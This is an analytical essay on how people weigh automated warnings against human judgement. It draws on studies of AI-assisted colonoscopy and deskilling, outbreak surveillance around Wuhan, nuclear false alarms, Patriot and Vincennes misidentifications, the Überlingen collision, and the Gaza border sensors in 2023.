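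In one experiment, fifty students searched sonar images for mines with advice from a program and a supposed human teammate. The program made the same number of errors for two groups of students, but the errors were mostly false alarms for one group and mostly missed mines for the other. The group with more false alarms trusted the teammate less, although both groups trusted the program about equally. Distrust of the program may have spread to the teammate, or the teammate may have looked better when the program was missing mines. The difference in trust in the teammate was barely statistically significant, and it was measured by questionnaires, not by whether students followed the teammate's warnings.

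People hold errors against whoever issues a warning. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) found that false alarms and missed tornadoes both reduced trust in the National Weather Service and people's stated willingness to respond, according to Lim and colleagues. In the survey by Trainor and colleagues, about 35% of respondents described a false alarm as a warning given without good cause, and some accused forecasters of lying. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) advises agencies to be open with the public to strengthen trust in the message and its source. But the lookout isn't responsible for the sensor's false alarms, so these findings don't show whether the officer would blame the lookout for them.

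The officer could also respond less to the lookout while trusting the lookout as much as before. After months of alarms and no attacks, the officer may decide that attacks come in only 1 in 6,000 watch periods, instead of 1 in 1,000. The lookout's report still has a likelihood ratio of 10, but it now raises the chance of an attack to only 0.17%, below the 0.2% that would justify a patrol.

Months without an attack are a fair reason for an officer to lower the estimated chance of one, but the false alarms should not affect that estimate, because the officer would have the same reason if the sensor had been silent all that time. Past quiet is also a poor guide when an enemy can rehearse in view of the sensors. On the night before the attack of 7 October 2023, Israeli officers thought the activation of SIM cards in Gaza might be another exercise.

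## What happens to human skill and reporting once a system does the detecting

Over months or years, people who depend on a warning system may lose their other evidence altogether, not just discount it. They practise detection less and may get worse at it. Managers cut posts, such as a lookout's, and other sources of evidence that the system seems to cover. A nurse whose worry never brings a doctor may stop phoning, although some hospitals guard against this by making nurses' concern a formal input to their warning scores. In such cases, an investigator who later looks for a dismissed report won't find one, because no report was made.

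### Why cutting the lookout can look sensible

The sensor at the guard post detects 95% of attacks and the lookout reports 60%. If they miss attacks independently, only the lookout notices 3% of attacks. With one attack in every 1,000 watch periods, the lookout catches an attack the sensor missed about once every 33,000 periods, or once every 30 years if each period lasts eight hours. A manager looking for savings would see the post paying decades of salary for one extra detection. This calculation leaves out the lookout's help in choosing which alarms deserve a patrol, which is harder to count.

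Without the lookout, the share of ordinary attacks that go undetected rises from 2% to 5%. If the attackers can disable the sensor, so that only 10% of their attacks set it off, removing the lookout raises the share from 36% to 90%. The post's records would not show this unless such attackers had already come. Israel's cuts to its human and open-source intelligence on Gaza before October 2023 may be a real example.

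### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is the classic account of how automation weakens the people who are supposed to back it up. It deals mainly with industrial plants where automatic controls run the process and an operator takes over if something goes wrong. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator therefore gets the hardest cases without the routine work that used to provide practice for them.

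An experienced operator can move a plant to a new level of output smoothly, with few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. After years of only watching, the experienced operator may overshoot too. It is then hard to tell whether swinging readings come from a fault in the plant or from the operator's corrections. Yet operators usually have to take over when something is already wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation.

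Operators also lose knowledge. People recall most easily what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. They also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge mentions that operators of manually controlled plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but someone who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time.

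These losses may not show at first. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would lack those skills. A plant could therefore pass every test in its first years, but 20 years later, with the same equipment, its operators could be much less able to take over if the automation failed.

Watching automatic controls doesn't keep operators alert or in practice. Even highly motivated people can't watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour, so designers add alarms, and then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Managers can make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand briefly in each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator. Operators of the most successful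 systems may need the most training, because they rarely have to step in.

The argument is convincing, but the paper offers little evidence on how quickly skills fade, and it deals more with controlling a process than with noticing problems. A nurse who has stopped looking for pallor may still recognise it at once. To find out whether detection gets worse, researchers have to test people without the system, both before and after they have used it.

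### Polish endoscopists before and after AI

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied doctors who use a camera to examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

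In late 2021, four Polish colonoscopy centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen. They were in a trial where the date determined whether the AI was on. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after, leaving out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the AI arrived. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

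| Examinations | Number | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After it arrived, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After it arrived, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The adenoma detection rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower.

The patients may have changed, however. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of the patients in the main comparison, so the researchers could adjust for it only roughly. The doctors may also have hurried, and the researchers had no record of how long they spent looking. The two centres with the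 highest rates beforehand had the largest falls, which could partly be chance, since unusually high rates tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

The examinations with the AI on add to the doubt about deskilling. An earlier trial found that this device raised detection by about 20%, which would have taken the original 28.4% to about 34%, but the actual rate was 25.3%. Either the later patients had fewer adenomas to find, or the doctors were looking less carefully even with the AI's help. If the patients explain most of the difference, there may have been little or no deskilling.

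Three months is also a short time in which to lose a skill built up over decades. Budzyń and colleagues use this point to argue that the doctors' skills would not have changed for an unrelated reason, but it counts equally against a loss of skill caused by the AI. They suggest that doctors used to the AI became less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they worked without it. That would be a change in effort, which could reverse much faster than a loss of skill.

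### Later studies from Norway and Japan

A Norwegian trial found no lasting decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. The odds ratio for the last phase compared with the first was 0.93 (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), so a lasting fall as large as the Polish estimate is unlikely.

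The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment, the 36.3% was no different from the original 31.9%. But these doctors had about 17 months' more practice by then, which could have hidden some loss of skill. Three of them also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors who no longer had the AI, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen's team suggests that the Polish decline, if real, may disappear once doctors stop using AI. A temporary decline would fit a change in effort. It would still matter if a hospital's AI broke down one morning, because the doctors would have been using it the day before.

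A Japanese study is closer to that situation. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) studied a centre that had AI in half its examination rooms for three years. They compared 2,356 examinations with AI and 2,356 similar ones without it, and found that detection without AI did not decline over time. As in Norway, growing experience may have offset some loss of skill.

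*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese results, suggests that the AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. It points out that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often without the AI as with it, and also found more of the larger adenomas. However, the centre did not assign patients at random, so those with more serious disease may have ended up in the rooms without AI.

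A temporary drop in effort fits these studies better than a lasting loss of skill, though a change in patients could explain the Polish result without any drop in effort or skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. Surveys add little to this evidence. In *Is AI ruining our skills?*, Lenharo (2026) reports that 77% of physicians in a US survey worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI, but that figure does not measure skill.

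### Who noticed the outbreak in Wuhan

Disease surveillance shows how much an automated system can depend on people elsewhere. ProMED, run by a non-profit society, relies on volunteer experts who assess outbreak reports and send them to nearly 80,000 subscribers. HealthMap, based at a Boston hospital, uses software to collect and sort reports. At Canada's Global Public Health Intelligence Network, software gathers about 7,000 news articles a day and removes half, and analysts working in nine languages review the rest.

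In late December 2019, doctors in Wuhan noticed patients with an unusual pneumonia. One doctor, Zhang Jixian, reported a cluster to the authorities around 27 December. On 30 December, internal notices from the city's health officials leaked online, and news outlets picked up the story. According to the External Review Panel's *Interim report for the review of the Global Public Health Intelligence Network* (2021), the Canadian analyst on duty spotted the outbreak at 10:30 that night, Ottawa time. ProMED and BlueDot, a Canadian company that uses AI to track outbreaks, identified it the same day.

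The Associated Press later reported that HealthMap's automatic alert went out about half an hour before ProMED's, but rated the outbreak's seriousness as only 3 out of 5. Marjorie Pollack, a ProMED editor, had started work some hours earlier after receiving an email about posts on Chinese social media. ProMED's message gave more detail, and Pollack seems to have judged the danger better than the software did. Both depended on somebody in Wuhan writing about the outbreak first.

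After the 2003 SARS epidemic, China built a computer system so that hospitals could report unexplained pneumonia directly to Beijing. The New York Times reported in March 2020 that hospitals in Wuhan had at first deferred to local officials, who were reluctant to pass on bad news. The reporting channel failed for political reasons, so better software in Beijing would not have supplied the missing reports.

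HealthMap uses ProMED as one of its sources. If a health agency stopped paying for ProMED's human moderators because HealthMap seemed to do the same job, HealthMap would get worse too.

### Automation and management in the Canadian network

Judging by its staffing and spending, the Canadian network looks like a case of machines replacing people. The Public Health Agency of Canada's *Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN) Independent Review Panel Final Report* (2021) shows that staffing fell from the equivalent of 16.4 full-time employees in 2010–11 to 10.9 in 2019–20. Meanwhile, the government spent C$7.9 million renewing the software. The network had issued between 21 and 90 alerts in most years of the previous decade, but it issued only one in 2019 and two in 2020, neither about the start of the pandemic.

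The review gives other reasons for most of this. The network lost two employees to a government-wide deficit reduction plan in 2012–13, and the agency attributed later changes to staff leave and shifting demands. Nothing in the review suggests that managers thought the software could do the analysts' work. The software was slow and unstable, and analysts lost time to its faults.

The alerts stopped because of managers' decisions. Some senior leaders feared that other countries would take an alert as the Canadian government's official position, and some of those overseeing the network could not say what alerts were for. In early 2019 managers required a vice-president to approve each alert but gave no written instructions for getting approval. Turnover among managers was high. Analysts also said they felt less free than before to exchange information informally with colleagues abroad, so this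 second channel may have weakened at the same time.

The network still detected the outbreak, including it in the daily report on 31 December, and the agency's leaders were notifying other departments on 1 January. The External Review Panel found no evidence that the network could have spotted it earlier. But only Canadian officials received the daily report. Subscribers abroad depended on the alerts, so they got no early warning directly from the network.

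More time passed before governments acted on what they knew. An international inquiry concluded that the outbreak probably already qualified as a global emergency when a World Health Organization (WHO) committee met on 22 January 2020, according to Health Policy Watch's *Sweeping Report on COVID Pandemic*, but the WHO did not declare one until 30 January.

Google Flu Trends is an older example of a system that seemed able to replace human reports. Starting in 2008, it estimated flu levels from internet searches, faster than the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) could compile reports from doctors. It missed much of the first wave of the 2009 pandemic, and in the winter of 2012–13 it estimated about twice as many flu-related doctor visits as the CDC recorded. People could see these errors because the CDC had kept collecting doctors' reports. Google stopped publishing the estimates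 in 2015.

### When lost skills do not matter

If a system detects more than people ever did, it may not matter that people get worse at detecting without it. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) quotes the surgeon Nabil Chehade, who used to worry that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, surgeons could treat many of those complications with keyhole or robotic surgery.

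Suppose a system improves detection by *b* when it is on, people's own detection falls by *l* when it is off, and it is off for a share *q* of cases. People and system together do better than people did before if

(1 − q) × b > q × l, or q < b / (b + l).

Budzyń and colleagues cite an average gain of 8.1 percentage points from AI in randomised trials. If the 6.0-point loss in Poland was real and caused by the AI, the AI could be off for up to 57% of examinations before the losses outweighed the gains. Most hospitals would easily stay below that limit.

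But the trials may overstate *b*. They compare examinations with and without AI during the same period, so if doctors have become worse at working without AI, the AI looks better than it is. In Poland, AI seemed to raise detection from 22.4% to 25.3%, but the rate had been 28.4% before AI was introduced. If the patients were comparable, AI brought no gain to offset the decline in doctors' unaided detection.

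Evidence on cancer itself would help settle this. In a national study reported by HMP Global Learning Network, 0.11% of patients developed bowel cancer 6 to 36 months after a colonoscopy in the AI era, compared with 0.21% before it, but other aspects of care could have changed between the two periods. The study's records also probably missed most advanced adenomas, since they show them in fewer than 0.2% of patients, while the Polish doctors found about six per 100 examinations. According to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, no randomised trial has yet shown that AI reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it.

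The formula also assumes that new cases resemble those the system was built and tested on. Pedersen and colleagues warn that patients with inflammatory bowel disease may have abnormal tissue that their AI was not trained to recognise. For these patients, the AI could help little even when switched on, so a doctor's own skill would matter more than *q* implies.

An adversary also makes the average misleading by disabling the system or waiting until it is off, as at the guard post. Disease surveillance can face both problems, since a new disease may not match what the software looks for and a government may hide an outbreak. The case for keeping human reporters is therefore stronger there than in colonoscopy, where there is no adversary.

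People also need a recently tested fallback, such as a second machine or staff who can still do the job unaided. Eric Poon, a health official at Duke Health whom Tanner quotes, says that "when the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable". A hospital can find out whether the discomfort matters by switching the AI off on some days and counting the adenomas its doctors find, as the Polish centres did. The doctors also get practice on those days, but they may miss more adenomas if the AI really is better at finding them.

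## Machine warnings with minutes or seconds to decide

The crew of an air-defence battery may have one minute before a missile arrives, and airline pilots on a collision course may have less. An endoscopist who is unsure about a growth can look at it again, but these crews and pilots can use only the evidence already in front of them or what somebody can tell them in a few seconds. Seven well-known cases between 1979 and 2003 had very different outcomes.

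### Nuclear alarms that people doubted

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the US–Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a mass Soviet raid, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. Somebody had mistakenly fed a test scenario into the live warning computer, and the staff on duty could not tell at first. In *NORAD False Alarm*, William Odom (1979) forwarded the explanation that Harold Brown, the defense secretary, wrote for President Carter. Command centres at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, received some satellite and radar data directly rather than through NORAD's computer. Within a minute, officers there noticed that the data did not fit an attack. The sensors were working normally and had detected nothing. An emergency conference declared the alarm false less than six minutes after it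 began. Fighters and an airborne command post took off, but no nuclear forces went on higher alert.

Brown was reassured that human judgement could override a computer's mistakes. But the officers had good data and little reason to expect a war. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, tensions were low and people were sceptical from the start. Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser, complained that such alerts were not rare and that officials had become complacent about them.

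The following June, people took longer to dismiss a cruder error. NORAD constantly sent the other command centres a message giving the number of incoming missiles, partly to check that the line worked. At about 2:25 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a faulty chip worth less than 50 cents began inserting 2s into this message. SAC's screen showed two missiles, and eighteen seconds later it showed 200. Other centres saw different totals at different times. Within about two minutes, SAC had ordered its bomber crews to board and start their engines. NORAD reported almost at once that no sensor had detected anything. Even so, the Pentagon's duty officer called a conference 14 minutes after the first reading. Ten minutes later the officer raised it to a higher level, although every command post by then believed that the data were wrong. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first reading.

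The fault returned three days later, while NORAD was trying to reproduce it. Officials did not escalate to the higher-level conference this time, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), but some SAC crews started their engines again. *Time* later published Brown's advice to Carter that the automated parts of the system might occasionally mislead people, but that there was no chance of anyone taking an irretrievable step as a result. Starting an engine is easy to reverse, so, like sending a patrol from the guard post, it can be worth doing on weak evidence. That defence of starting the engines is stronger for 3 June than for 6 June, when everyone knew the system had been producing false messages.

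Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was in command of a bunker near Moscow that received data from early-warning satellites. The computer reported an American missile launch, then four more. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes the high political tension of that autumn, when the United States was about to deploy new missiles in Europe. Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks before the alarm.

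Petrov's main reason for judging the alarm false, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, was that a real American attack would have involved far more than five missiles. He also distrusted the satellites. He had spent much of his working time adjusting their software, and Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) notes that the system had entered service before it was fully ready. His third reason, that ground radars showed nothing, was weak at first, because they cannot detect a missile until it rises above the horizon some minutes after launch.

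The number of missiles was much better evidence. Suppose only 1 in 100 real attacks would have begun with as few as five missiles, but half of all false alarms would have shown that few. Seeing five missiles then makes the odds of an attack 50 times lower than after an alarm that didn't give a number.

The cause was sunlight reflected off cloud tops, which a satellite had registered as launches. The Soviet government kept the incident secret, so there is no published inquiry like the American ones. The popular claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war is probably too strong. The computer passed alarms up the chain of command automatically, at least three levels of command stood above the bunker, and Soviet plans called for waiting until nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory. But Petrov could not know what his superiors would do if he told them the attack was real.

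### Confirmation by a second kind of sensor

Before treating a missile warning as real, American officers check whether two sensors that work by different physical principles both show the attack, a practice known as dual phenomenology. Satellites detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust, while radars detect radio waves reflected from the missile. Sunlit clouds can cause a false alarm in a heat sensor but not in a radar. The rising moon caused a false alarm in an American warning radar in 1960, as Russia Matters mentions, but the moon does not look like rocket exhaust to a heat sensor.

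Suppose each sensor gives a false alarm in 1 of every 1,000 watch periods. If the causes are unrelated, both will give one in the same period only once in a million periods. But requiring both sensors to agree also means missing more attacks. If each detects 95% of attacks, both will detect only about 90%, and an enemy who blinds one of them can delay the response. The second sensor also needs time to detect the attack. An intercontinental missile flies for about half an hour, so officers can wait several minutes for the radars, but a missile from a submarine near the coast may leave them almost no time.

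A second sensor does not help if the fault lies further along the chain. The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 came from a computer and from communications equipment, so more sensors would not have prevented them. Officers caught the errors because some data reached them by another route. In June 1980 SAC had only a partial check of this kind. It had its own feed from the sensors that watched for submarine-launched missiles, but when its screen showed 2,020 land-based missiles, it had to rely on NORAD to find out whether the radars had detected them.

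### The Patriot batteries in Iraq

Patriot is a US Army system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait detected a British Tornado jet descending towards its base. The computer labelled it an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and showed it heading straight for the battery. The system sent an electronic query called IFF (identification friend or foe) and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen on board.

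The RAF's board of inquiry, whose findings appear in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), concluded that the crew had followed their rules of engagement. It blamed much of what surrounded them:

- The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have, and were so broad that a descending aircraft could meet them.
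- The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second type of IFF that all coalition aircraft used.
- Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew reached headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio and knew little about who else was flying.
- The Army had trained crews to react quickly and trust the system, with little practice at spotting false alarms.

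The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have changed its label as the aircraft changed course. The American investigation's explanation was narrower. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command attributed the mistaken identification to the failed IFF.

Eleven days later, a Patriot interceptor killed Lieutenant Nathan White, who was flying an F/A-18 back to the carrier *Kitty Hawk*. Central Command found that two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). The batteries had the same type of radar and software, and the command centre was relying on their reports, so the agreement between the three was weaker confirmation than it may have seemed.

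Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the 1970s, gives a more detailed account in *Patriot Wars*. After the loss of the Tornado, units put their launchers on standby so that somebody would take a second look before firing. Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only for them to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker and found White's jet instead. The investigation summary quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* suggests a more deliberate decision, by staff who thought they had to launch quickly. If Hawley is right, the second look failed because the officer did not know, or forgot, what the default setting would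 do.

Trusting Patriot was usually right when it reported a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and destroyed at least eight. Counting the false track that killed White, nine of these ten engagements were against real missiles. Reports of anti-radiation missiles deserved much less trust. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. Even if Patriot mislabelled an aircraft on only one of them, and Iraq fired one anti-radiation missile in the whole campaign, half of the anti-radiation missile reports would have been false. A crew trained simply to trust the system had no reason to treat the two types of report differently.

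Kahn and colleagues trace this trust to the Army's 2002 guidance, which made automatic engagement the default, and to Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War, which made people less inclined to question the system. Hawley adds that the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for destroying nuclear warheads at the edge of space, where there are no friendly aircraft to hit. The Navy's Aegis system can also fire automatically, but the Navy has several sailors identify each contact and teaches them that IFF may malfunction. These practices might not have saved the Tornado, because the Navy training manual that Kahn and colleagues quote also told sailors to assume a contact was an enemy if time was short and they could not get the right IFF response.

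After White's death, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to ask permission, so in Hawley's view the rule left Patriot unable to defend against them, though luckily there were no more to stop.

### The airliner that the crew thought was diving

The cruiser USS *Vincennes* carried the Aegis combat system when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655 on 3 July 1988. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compared the crew's testimony with the ship's data tapes. The tapes show the airliner climbing steadily to 13,500 feet, where the first missile hit it. But just before the captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire, a petty officer repeatedly reported that the plane was descending. The officer advising Rogers on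 air threats passed this on without checking his own console, which would have shown the climb. He later testified that he "reacted to people" he knew to be reliable, not to data.

The crew already believed that the aircraft was an F-14 fighter. An operator had picked up an IFF code that Iranian F-14s used, probably from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, the airport the airliner had just left. The operator's equipment did not follow the airliner automatically, and because nobody adjusted it, it kept receiving signals from the area around the airport for almost 90 seconds. So the ship's equipment helped cause the mistake, although it also recorded the correct altitude.

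Rogers learned of the possible threat about three minutes and 40 seconds before deciding to fire. The *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats, one of its guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots had thrown books and equipment around the control room. Intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and the aircraft did not answer the ship's radio warnings. The large screens Rogers was watching could not display altitude.

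Some people suspected that the aircraft was an airliner. One officer told Rogers that it might be commercial, and Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgment. On the frigate USS *Sides*, about 18 miles away, a sailor identified it as a regular Iranian passenger flight and recalled reporting this to the officer in charge of the ship's weapons, who did not remember hearing it. The captain of the *Sides* judged the aircraft harmless, partly because it would not pass close to his own ship, a reason that did not apply to the *Vincennes*.

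The crew's experience may also have misled them. More than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the Gulf every week, but American ships rarely had reason to challenge them. Of the 150 radio challenges the ships had issued in the month before, 125 were to Iranian military aircraft and only two were to airliners. The crew could easily have concluded that an aircraft worth challenging was almost never an airliner.

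Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, found no negligence. He thought stress had played a major part, and that the petty officer may have unconsciously distorted the data to fit the expected attack, which the Navy's medical advisers called "scenario fulfillment". A simpler possibility is that the petty officer read out the range, which was falling, and others took it for the altitude. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computer. General George Crist of Central Command thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted this because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked.

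Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian, but Crowe's review contradicts this. Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, a task its designers had left to the crew. The system's altitude reading was correct, but the crew did not reject an identification of the aircraft as an airliner, because the system never made one.

### Two instructions over Überlingen

Airliners carry a device called TCAS that exchanges signals with nearby aircraft. If two aircraft are about to collide, it tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev and a DHL cargo Boeing were approaching each other at the same altitude over Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller in Zurich, who was working alone at two consoles, noticed late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to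 descend. The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out the conflict, but the controller repeated the instruction and the crew kept descending. The Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. They collided 36 seconds after the TCAS instructions, killing all 71 people on board.

Germany's air accident investigators reported in 2004 that the controller had noticed the danger too late and that the Tupolev's crew had acted against a TCAS command. They also found that the international rules and the airlines' instructions for TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The controller did not know which command the Tupolev's crew had received from TCAS. Maintenance work had disabled part of his own collision warning system. It had also disabled the main telephone lines, so colleagues at a neighbouring centre who saw the danger could not get through.

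A crew that trusts the controller more than TCAS should still follow TCAS, provided that the other crew is doing the same. TCAS sends the two aircraft in opposite directions, while a controller who doesn't know its instructions may send both the same way. Two Japan Airlines jets had narrowly avoided a collision 17 months earlier after one crew followed a controller instead of TCAS. In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization clarified that pilots must follow TCAS when it conflicts with a controller's instructions.

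### What separated good decisions from bad ones

| Case | Time | Independent evidence within reach | If people did nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| NORAD, 1979 | Under 6 minutes to settle | Satellite and radar data by a separate route | No launch |
| NORAD, 3 June 1980 | 32 minutes to settle | Some data by a separate route, and NORAD's denials | No launch |
| Petrov, 1983 | Minutes | Very little until radars could see the missiles | The alarm went to higher command anyway |
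| *Vincennes*, 1988 | 3 minutes 40 seconds | The altitude display, other ships | No launch |
| Überlingen, 2002 | 36 seconds | TCAS, for a crew relying on the controller | Collision, unless the other crew moved |
| Tornado, 2003 | About 1 minute | Almost none | A real missile could have hit the battery |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Very little | Almost none | Launch, once the launchers were ready |

More time could help only if the crew had something useful to check. The crew of the *Vincennes* had more than three times as long as the Patriot crew that attacked the Tornado, and several consoles showed the correct altitude. A quick look might have corrected the report that the aircraft was descending. The Patriot crew could have studied their screen for the whole minute without learning that the Tornado was British.

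Petrov expected any attack to be large, so a warning of five missiles seemed wrong to him. On the *Vincennes*, people may have counted their expectation of an attack twice. Recent Iranian attacks were a fair reason to start with a higher estimate of the danger. But if the same expectation also led the petty officer to misread the altitude, the officers who heard the report were treating an effect of that expectation as new evidence.

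Defaults matter most when people have no time to think. In the nuclear cases, a confused or hesitant officer could not start a war by doing nothing. In the F/A-18 case, commanders had tried to get the same protection by putting launchers on standby, but one ambiguous order removed it.

Training can teach people to question colleagues as well as machines. In December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg*, of the same class as the *Vincennes*, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Both crew members survived. TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* lists the Navy's explanations, including too little joint training and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning people did not challenge a mistake firmly enough. The published summary omits what the ship's system had shown, so it is unclear whether the crew believed a false reading or overlooked a correct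 one.

A fixed rule about whether to follow the machine or a person saves time, but it has to suit the system. Following the machine works for TCAS because the device measures the danger directly and coordinates both aircraft. The same rule led to the deaths of the Tornado's crew because Patriot identified objects indirectly, from how they moved. But a rule of always following people would have kept the Tupolev descending.

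### Why famous cases are a poor guide

Investigations and books cover disasters and narrow escapes, but usually not flights where the crew followed a TCAS instruction to climb and landed safely. Even a much longer list of famous cases therefore could not show whether people trust machines too much or too little, because it would leave out most of the occasions when they trusted a machine and were right.

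No nuclear missile attack has ever followed a nuclear alarm, so everyone who doubted one turned out to be right. An officer who dismissed every alarm without looking at the screen would have been right every time, as Petrov was. We therefore have to judge Petrov's decision by his reasons, because the outcome alone can't show whether he decided well.

Even NORAD's routine records were incomplete. Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater, who investigated the false alarms for the US Senate, found that the command centres held 1,500 to 2,000 low-level conferences a year about possible missiles, and judged fewer than 100 a year to be potential threats to North America. These conferences all began with something a sensor had really detected. Computers and communications equipment also produced false data two or three times a year, but nobody kept a record of it before June 1980.

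## The warnings on the Gaza border before 7 October 2023

Israeli commanders had more than a year to consider the attack that Hamas, the armed Islamist group that governed Gaza, carried out on 7 October 2023. The attackers broke through the border at about 6:30 that morning, killed more than 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages. Israel had spent heavily on a barrier with sensors, and lookouts, analysts and an informant had all warned of an attack. The disaster was partly a case of trusting machines over people, as it is often described, but officers also dismissed signals that their own machines had picked up.

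Hanauer and Connell (2024), in *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*, studied the failure for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that does research for the US government. They relied mostly on press reports because Israel had held no independent inquiry, so some details may be wrong.

### A barrier that could give minutes of notice

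The barrier stood six metres high and cost about $1.5 billion. It had sensors to detect movement and remote-controlled machine guns, which in theory let the army post fewer soldiers at the border. According to The Jerusalem Post, summarising an investigation by the Israeli broadcaster N12, most of the money went to the underground section, because Hamas had used tunnels in the 2014 war. Only 122 million of about 5 billion shekels, or 2.4%, paid for the fence above ground. A senior officer told N12 that this fence could delay attackers for 15 minutes but could not withstand explosives or even a tractor.

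Hanauer and Connell point out that even working sensors would have given only several minutes' notice, because attackers would already have been on their way. Even perfect sensors might therefore have given no warning on 6 October, because nobody had started to cross. The lack of an alarm was no evidence against a lookout who said that Hamas was preparing to cross some other day.

Hamas attacked the warning system first. *The October 7 Hamas attack* (Carchidi, 2023) describes drones dropping explosives on the generators of communications towers and on some of the remote-controlled guns. Snipers shot at cameras and ammunition boxes, and jamming stopped the army's local headquarters from alerting other units. Hamas fired about 3,000 rockets in 20 minutes as cover while its fighters broke through the fence with bulldozers and explosives and flew over it on paragliders.

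Carchidi argues that the equipment worked as designed and that Hamas got around it, so the failure was one of human strategy. This seems to understate the equipment's shortcomings, since a border sensor has to work when an enemy attacks it, and small drones were a familiar threat by 2023. Hanauer and Connell could not establish whether the army had ever assessed how the sensors might fail or planned for operating without them. A former adviser on tunnel warfare told N12 that he had suggested an exercise in which somebody played Hamas and tried to breach the barrier, but he didn't think it had taken place.

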